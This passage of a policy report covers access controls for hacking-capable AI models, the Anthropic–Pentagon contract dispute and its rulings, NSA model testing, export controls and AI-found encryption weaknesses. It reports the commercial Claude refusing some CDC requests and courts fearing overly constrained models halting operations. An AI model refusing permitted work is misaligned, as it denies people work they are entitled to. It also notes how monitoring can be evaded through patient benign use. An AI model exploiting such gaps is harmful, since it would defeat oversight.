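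A hospital in an unfriendly country could pass the checks on its request, its permission and its past behaviour, and still be refused because of where it is. Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the model's abilities to another use and whether a government could compel the hospital to hand over access. Both could happen even if the hospital is honest. The company can't easily prevent this through monitoring, since an intelligence officer using the hospital's account could begin with months of harmless work. Refusing access hurts patients who have no say in their government's behaviour. A company could reduce that harm by sending the hospital finished fixes, or by having a trusted firm scan its software, without giving it an account. That would be slower, but the hospital mostly needs working patches and has little use for an exploit.

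The original identity check doesn't stop a criminal who gets hold of a vetted person's account, so stopping them depends on account security and monitoring. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, which makes a stolen password useless by itself. Anthropic makes Defense Access members replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting such keys from them. It also caps approved users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, so there are fewer accounts to steal.

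These measures can lock out honest members. OpenAI warns that people who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may never get their accounts back. The measures also do little to stop a vetted person from willingly helping a criminal. Only monitoring can catch that, and it can fail, as the outsiders' two weeks of access to Mythos Preview in April showed.

How long a review takes can matter as much as its outcome. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Even two days is a long wait during a break-in, so a company investigating an attack, as Hugging Face was in July, would need to have been approved before the attack began.

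### Who got in and who waited

The first decisions about access to Mythos Preview don't fit neatly into any of these checks. Britain had access by late April 2026 through its AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, and the NSA's British counterparts said they could also use the model through the institute, according to Axios.

CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure from hackers, did not have access. Axios' *Scoop*, a report from that month citing two sources, found that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, while the NSA was using it and the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it. The Treasury was still negotiating for access. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials trying to get more civilian agencies access.

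By mid-June CISA had full access to Mythos Preview. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency had received the model about a week earlier but still lacked clear guidance from the White House. That was roughly nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Its head start over open-weight models lasted less than five months, so CISA missed nearly half of it.

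Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Doubts about CISA's identity or purpose can't have been the reason, since its whole job is defence. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether the resulting turmoil had slowed it down. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have made negotiations harder, but it didn't stop the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, from getting access. An agency with good technical staff that pushed hard for access probably had an advantage over one that was losing people.

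JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, but outsiders can't tell how many other banks got early access because Anthropic didn't name most of the other early members. Governments and international bodies outside the first group had to wait, though NATO reportedly got access in the June expansion. In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 through security companies and its verification programme, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

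A bank or ministry can also benefit without its own account. Under a programme described in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), approved security companies can use GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards in the products and services they sell. This reaches many organisations quickly, and OpenAI doesn't have to vet each one. But customers have to pay the security company and rely on it to choose what to scan and which findings to pass on.

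### The complaint of unequal access

The most common complaint is that restricting access mainly protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. Andrew O'Shei, a software developer who teaches in Paris, makes this argument in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), though he accepts that restriction gives defenders a useful head start. The open-source projects that those companies rely on cannot afford such contracts, and their maintainers will have to deal with the flaws that other people's AI tools find.

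The early customer lists partly support this. The Hacker News (2026) names the customers that received GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, and almost all are large companies, including Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM and PwC. Such companies have staff who can complete the applications, and many already hold the security certificates that count as evidence.

O'Shei's point about money is less convincing for the lower tiers. Open-source maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access as individuals on an ordinary paid plan, and OpenAI says that no purchase or contract guarantees a place in Daybreak. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of free usage for open-source developers, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites maintainers, non-profit groups and critical infrastructure operators to apply, though it doesn't promise them funding or access.

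The companies can also argue that equal access is a poor goal. OpenAI states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026)). A maintainer fixing a program usually doesn't need to attack a live network, so giving them less access can be reasonable. Access would be somewhat unequal even without vetting, because a wealthy company can pay for far more runs of a publicly available model than a volunteer can.

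These replies justify different levels of access better than they justify long waits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) argues that defenders have limited time before advanced hacking tools become widely available. If so, a small organisation that waits months for approval loses much of the benefit, even if it eventually gets the same model. Faster reviews would help, as would letting a trusted body such as a national cybersecurity agency vouch for many small applicants at once.

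But access alone won't fix much open-source software, because maintainers already can't keep up with the flaws Anthropic reports to them. Free use of a model can help them write and test fixes, but someone still has to review each one, and neither company's credits pay for that person's time.

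## When a company limits what a state customer may do

Deciding what a state agency may do with a model is separate from vetting, which determines whether a customer may have the model at all. A company might refuse a model to an allied spy service that only wanted to check its own network, yet supply one to an American agency under a contract that forbids some of what the agency wants to do.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began as a disagreement about use. Anthropic was willing to supply its Claude models, but not for every purpose, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company's products altogether. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, so that name appears in some quotations.)

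### The two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a person deciding to.

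The company thought Claude was too unreliable to control such weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Its main worry about surveillance was that AI would make possible things lawmakers had not foreseen.

Neither side described a planned operation that the limits would have stopped. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to having the limits at all. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the Pentagon found the definitions vague and wanted assurance that it could use AI for every lawful purpose.

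Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei, who had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused on 26 February.

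The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth made the supply-chain label official in early March.

### Foreign hacking was allowed

Neither of the uses Anthropic refused includes breaking into foreign networks. The district court found that by January 2026 the policy that applied to the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The surveillance limit protected only Americans. So if Anthropic's engineers have helped the NSA with offensive work, as the Financial Times reported, that would not in itself break the limits the company defended in court. The company's "initial ethical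 stand", as CPO Magazine calls it, concerned other uses, though some critics saw a contradiction between it and the NSA work.

Anthropic's position on hacking had changed, though. In June 2024, when it first announced exceptions for selected government agencies, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations". The company may think an authorised government operation can be offensive without being malicious. The court record only summarises the later policy, so outsiders can't tell how Anthropic distinguishes the two.

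OpenAI's public usage policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids breaking into other people's systems and any national security or intelligence use that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. A government hacking team would therefore need permission, and the policy doesn't specify what OpenAI would approve. Google's generative AI policy, from December 2024, forbids malware and has no separate rule for governments, but it lets Google make exceptions when the public benefit outweighs the harm. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

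These rules apply to ordinary customers, and a government contract can replace them, as Anthropic's did. The full terms of OpenAI's and Google's classified work are not public, so what those terms allow state hackers to do is largely unknown.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
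|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling on the label | Illegal (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first label and the wider bans. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other label, weighing the military's needs in wartime against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic could then work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon. Contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reports.

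In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She thought Section 3252 targeted hidden sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment, had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael later declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Government lawyers backed away from that claim after the company gave evidence that it could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had it. They argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with the next version.

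*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that Lin did not give Anthropic a right to military contracts. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it couldn't punish Anthropic in its unrelated business.

The appeals court's majority took the worry about future versions more seriously. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that its good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

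*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's ruling gives a fairly mundane example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

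Another of the judges' concerns applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that the 2018 law applies only to deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

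The rulings are compatible on the law, because the two statutes differ and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one. They are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that officials acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court found that they acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin's account better explains why Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written a risk assessment, but the appeals court's better explains why Anthropic could campaign for AI safety for years without similar trouble.

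On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of December 2026 no decision is public, so the label under the 2018 law still stands.

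### The NSA's exception

The label should also cover the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* points out that the agency was using Mythos Preview by April, while the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Defense One reports that the NSA had "carveouts", but nobody has published their terms. The Pentagon had allowed 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. This grace period can't fully explain the exception, because the NSA was adopting a new product that came out a month after the removal order.

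Other agencies wanted the model too. In April an administration official told Axios that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic. Lin took the government's continuing cooperation as further evidence that it did not believe its own warnings. Officials may instead have seen some risk and decided that Mythos was worth it, at least for an agency that is good at isolating software. But if the NSA could manage the risk, the Pentagon could probably have managed it elsewhere with a milder measure than a general ban.

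### The June 2026 directive

In June, while both cases were still open, a national security directive told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It also encouraged them to use a range of suppliers so the government wouldn't depend on a single company, according to Defense One.

Excluding Anthropic makes it harder for the government to find enough suppliers, because so few companies build frontier models. But if it does find enough, a refusal by any one of them will matter much less. If five companies could do a job and each independently had a 50% chance of accepting the government's terms, the chance that at least one would accept is 97% (1 − 0.5^5). The real chance may be higher, because the companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

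### The case for a company veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. A company's power to forbid lawful uses of its model is now usually called a "veto", though that is a strong word for a contract term when the customer can go elsewhere. People defend this power on three main grounds.

**The company knows the model's limits.** Anthropic trains and tests Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits were based on an understanding of how the models behave and fail. However, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it, and they know far more about the operations. Knowing a model's weaknesses justifies warning a customer more than it justifies overruling one, and that justification disappears once the model becomes reliable. Government lawyers helped Anthropic's case by arguing that AI models are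 "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware, as Fortune reports. If so, the Pentagon should take the maker's warnings more seriously.

**The law lags behind the technology.** American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. If this is lawful only because Congress never imagined it, "all lawful uses" protects people very little. One objection is that Congress should close the gap itself, because a company that closes it has made a rule nobody voted for. This would be a serious problem if the company had the only capable model, but it is a smaller one when there are several suppliers and Congress can overrule any of them.

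**The company shares responsibility for what it helps to do.** Amodei said that Anthropic could not accept the Pentagon's terms "in good conscience". But commanders and officials answer for lawful operations, and a company that makes army trucks doesn't approve their routes, though it can still decline to build a weapon it objects to. The comparison suggests that an AI company may refuse broad uses it can foresee, without having any say over particular missions.

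### The case against it

**Elected governments should decide which lawful uses to pursue.** Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. This argument is persuasive about what the military may do, but it doesn't follow that every company has to help. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* but accepts that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over its lawful uses.

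**A company can set limits arbitrarily.** The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). According to Michael, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would need to call it in real time for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president.

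Case-by-case decisions by a company would be dangerous during an operation, but a contract can prevent this by fixing the limits in advance. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for about two years. Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. New limits do appear, such as the December block on codebreaking, though the NSA reportedly wanted that one. Governments can be arbitrary too. In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both to ban Claude and to commandeer it.

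**Refusal may hand the contract to a less careful rival.** OpenAI's deal, made hours after Anthropic's punishment, looks like an example, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If those terms are firm, Anthropic's refusal may have made it easier for a rival to get similar ones. Amodei doubted that they were firm and called the agreement's safety measures "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google. In any case, if every company accepted a state's terms because it expected a rival to accept them, no company would refuse.

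A company therefore has a good case for openly ruling out broad categories of use before it signs a contract, but the government can reasonably object to letting a supplier approve or reject individual operations.

### A lawful operation the company can't see

Suppose an intelligence agency has secret but lawful authority to break into a foreign telephone company and copy its call records. It uses a model on a classified network, where the maker can't see its requests. The contract allows foreign hacking but forbids mass surveillance of Americans. The stolen records include millions of calls between foreigners and Americans, and the agency wants the model to sort all the records.

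The agency's lawyers might say that it collected the American records only incidentally. The company might call the sorting mass surveillance, but it doesn't know the sorting is happening. Its expertise is also little help, because the disagreement is about the data, not how well the model works. The worry that the law lags is strongest here, since the legal reasoning may be secret too. The company bears less responsibility for an operation it didn't know about, though it could have foreseen something like this when it agreed to allow foreign hacking.

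Secrecy also weakens the case against a company veto. Voters can't judge an operation they never hear about, so democratic control depends on congressional committees and internal inspectors. The company can't see the operation or reach the model, so there is little reason to fear that it will interfere halfway through. This also means that a careful supplier is no more able to notice a problem than a careless one.

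Any limit therefore has to work without the company watching. A contract term still binds the agency, and the agency's lawyers will probably consider it when they approve an operation. But the district court describes Anthropic's Pentagon limits as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Even if an insider reported a breach, secrecy could keep the dispute out of court. In 2011 the US Supreme Court declined to resolve part of a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft because doing so could have exposed state secrets, and it gave neither side relief on that part. The company's most practical remedy is to withhold the next version. That would hurt the Pentagon, which can't rely forever on models that are never updated ("trapped in amber", in the appeals court's phrase).

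Limits that a company trains into a model still apply, but they work best for requests that are plainly wrong no matter who makes them. In this example, the model would be given telephone records, but might not be given information about whose they were or what a secret order allowed. A mistaken refusal would be the kind of failure the appeals court feared. The ruling also makes such training legally risky, because the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover a model trained to refuse lawful tasks, even if the company was open about the training.

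Staff with security clearances can see work that their employer can't. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that cleared contractors had always worked alongside operators in secret hacking programmes, so Anthropic's engineers at the NSA would not be unusual. Such engineers could warn an agency that it was misusing a model, or refuse to take part. But they are more likely to catch a technical mistake than to stop an operation, because the agency decides what they see, secrecy rules restrict what they can tell their employer, and their main job is to make the model useful.

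An independent inspector inside the government might be better able to check whether an agency keeps to the limits. The government version of Claude already records risk scores for users' requests, and Anthropic can't read them. An inspector general with the right clearance could compare those records with the limits in the contract and report any breach to Congress. The company would learn no secrets and could not interrupt an operation, but the agency would know that someone might check. No such arrangement is publicly known. It would also need an inspector who could displease the president without losing the job, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

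## Governments as both gatekeepers and customers

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on lawful uses, other parts of the US government were limiting who could use the company's models. Officials objected to organisations that Anthropic wanted to give access to, and in June 2026 they barred foreigners from using its newest models. The government has also set up a secret test to decide which future models need special handling. The NSA has the main say over that test and also wants to use the models.

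### The executive order of 2 June 2026

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but can place few duties on private companies unless Congress has already passed a law that allows it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for AI models that are good at hacking. It has five steps:

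1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
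4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit. But it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged, and those powers became important within weeks.

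Under the executive order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Summaries often describe the period instead as a wait before public release, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* does. A developer can also give the government less time or choose not to take part.

A developer can't opt out of the test, though, because the NSA can assess any model it can get hold of. The agency has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a bank choosing a supplier or an official considering export controls might well treat it as a warning.

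The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for the flaws that the models find, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Companies can voluntarily use it to coordinate their searches, check the results and decide which fixes are most urgent. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Organisations like these benefited least from the early access schemes.

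The administration presents all this as light regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts it with the Biden administration's "top-down" approach. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considers the order voluntary in form but thinks it builds significant machinery that a later president or Congress could make compulsory.

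### From 90 days to 30

Officials had argued for weeks about who should test the models. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over it, according to a May Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Several large technology companies had already agreed that month to share models with the government before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, and officials were not blocking any releases.

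A draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version set the limit at 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

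The length of the wait affects defenders as well as sales. If an open-weight model matches a new closed model about six months after the closed one is ready, a 90-day wait would use up half of the time in which only defenders and other approved users could have a model that capable. A 30-day wait would use up a sixth. If the government tests the model while the company is still finishing its own checks, as Sacks expects, defenders would lose no time.

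### How far the programme had got by December

A White House official said agencies had finished the framework for companies by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not reveal what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers had to guess at the thresholds and the list of trusted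 partners.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model had to be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security. That definition left out open-weight models, and nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art".

The framework was finished, but testing had not necessarily begun. On 12 August the White House was still working on testing standards and on the roles of CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Defense One, the NSA's deputy director said two weeks later that his agency was talking to the leading developers, but his remarks did not establish that any of them had supplied a model through the programme. In September, Axios found that companies still had basic questions, including how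 to approach the government and who would review their models. One source summarised the definition by saying that companies would know when they were making a new frontier model. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a further set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

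By early December the government was clearly examining some unreleased models, since Anthropic and OpenAI said they had given it findings from theirs. It is less clear whether this happened under the June framework or separate arrangements with each company. There is still no public list of covered models, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's director has designated any.

### The objection to a wider Mythos programme

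The US government limited access to models before it had a formal process for doing so. In spring 2026, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. The White House reportedly objected, partly because computing capacity was scarce.

A shortage of computers is an odd reason for a regulator to give, because it doesn't make a model more dangerous. It makes more sense coming from a customer, since each new member of Project Glasswing would compete for capacity with existing users, including the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the White House was still negotiating for more access of its own at the end of April.

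Officials could also have had good security reasons, since outsiders had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. But if the government was protecting its own share of a scarce service, water companies and hospitals may have waited so that federal agencies could get faster answers.

The objection seems to have caused at most a delay. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced its expansion to about 150 more organisations, more than twice as many as in the disputed plan.

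### The June export restrictions

Export controls limit which goods and technology can go to foreigners. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Later that month, the administration imposed export controls on both models and told the company to bar foreign nationals, citing national security. The concern is understandable for Mythos 5, which runs without the filters on hacking requests. With Fable 5, a weaker model answers those requests, so the concern is less clear unless officials doubted that the filters would hold or feared that foreign developers would use the model's answers to copy it.

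The restrictions also affected Americans, because Anthropic had to pull back the release of both models. That may have been the only safe way to comply. A company that doesn't know every user's nationality can't reliably exclude foreigners without excluding many other people.

Some of the excluded users worked for the NSA. One of two people who spoke anonymously to Defense One said that on 19 June the agency told some of its analysts they would lose access to Mythos. The other said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams had lost Mythos altogether because their permission came through Project Glasswing. In all three accounts, a government decision interrupted the government's own security work, but the accounts differ on how much of that work was affected.

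The administration later eased and then lifted the restrictions. Defense One reports that the ones that had affected the NSA's access were gone by 27 August.

The episode shows how little the voluntary order limits the government's power. Within three weeks of signing up to a process without licences, officials used a different law to take two models away from most of their users. It also shows that "the government" is several organisations with different aims. If the officials who imposed the controls had been acting for the NSA, they would probably have made sure its analysts kept their accounts.

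### The encryption warning

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding a very large number's two prime factors. If someone finds a shortcut, everyone using the method has to move to one based on different mathematics, because patching a single program won't fix the problem.

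Mathematicians have already designed "post-quantum" cryptography to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA and methods based on elliptic curves. Governments and companies have been moving to it for years, but slowly, because no quantum computer can yet break the older methods.

In 2026 AI made the move more urgent. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately and testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government. The public learned of it in early December, over a confusing week that Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, set out:

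- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum methods. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical.
- On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate speeding up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the agency joined CISA and the White House's cyber office in denying that there was any "immediate and widespread threat".
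- On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement to calm people down.

Wednesday's warning concerned the old methods, which the new methods in Monday's result are meant to replace, though many readers understandably thought both were about the same thing. According to the joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses behind the warning don't affect the official post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the company's papers on the new methods.

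The NSA's notice referred to "recent discoveries" that affect some cryptography in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026), but it didn't name the methods. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026). Investors had little other information, and the price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

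A weakness can be urgent even if nobody can use it yet. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, as Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, reports. The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for this. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to better encryption takes *y* years, and the old encryption will last *z* years, the data is in danger when

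*x* + *y* > *z*.

A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for ten years, sent over a network that will take three years to upgrade, is in danger if anyone can break the old encryption within 13 years. The AI findings shorten the time until the encryption can be broken (*z*) by an unknown amount. Organisations can easily change only the time they take to upgrade (*y*), which is why Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

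### The reported request to pause

The day after the joint statement, Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it.

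VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret system of regulation. If he is right, the programme is much less voluntary than the order suggests.

The article names no sources, models or dates for this claim. Its headline credits the NSA, but the text attributes both the request to pause and the rejection of models to the administration as a whole. It also doesn't say that the rejected models were all unreleased, so they could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government forced back in June. The order gives nobody the power to reject a model, so officials would have had to use export controls or persuasion.

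The NSA replied on 8 December that it was not slowing AI, and it pushed back on reports that it had asked companies to pause codebreaking research (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow that research (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The two reports are compatible, because an agency can truthfully deny slowing AI in general after asking for a pause in one small field, and the NSA could deny making a request that came from another part of the government.

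The companies' position is also mixed. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like an answer to a request for a pause. Yet the companies restricted access to their findings, kept their methods and the exact dates secret, and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on encryption. These measures gave officials much of the secrecy, though perhaps not the pause, that they reportedly wanted.

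### The conflict-of-interest argument

Critics of the NSA's role don't have to assume that anyone there is acting in bad faith. Their argument has four premises:

1. The NSA gains when flaws stay open.
2. It sees new models before most defenders do.
3. Its tests are secret, so outsiders can't check the results.
4. Its advice affects when a model comes out or who gets it.

If all four are true, the agency's advice on releases could serve its own operations, and nobody outside would know.

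Part of the NSA's job is to use software flaws to spy, which is why the United States needs a process for deciding whether to keep or disclose them. General Rudd, who heads the NSA and decides which models are covered, also heads Cyber Command, whose commanders want more cyber operations than it can supply. He therefore judges how dangerous a hacking tool is while leading two organisations that would like to have it.

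The order's purpose is early access, though people describe its aim differently. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* refers to an "early look" that makes the government more aware of risks. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was more direct in May, saying it would be "insane" not to make sure the NSA had "the most capable hacking tools" (Defense One, 2026).

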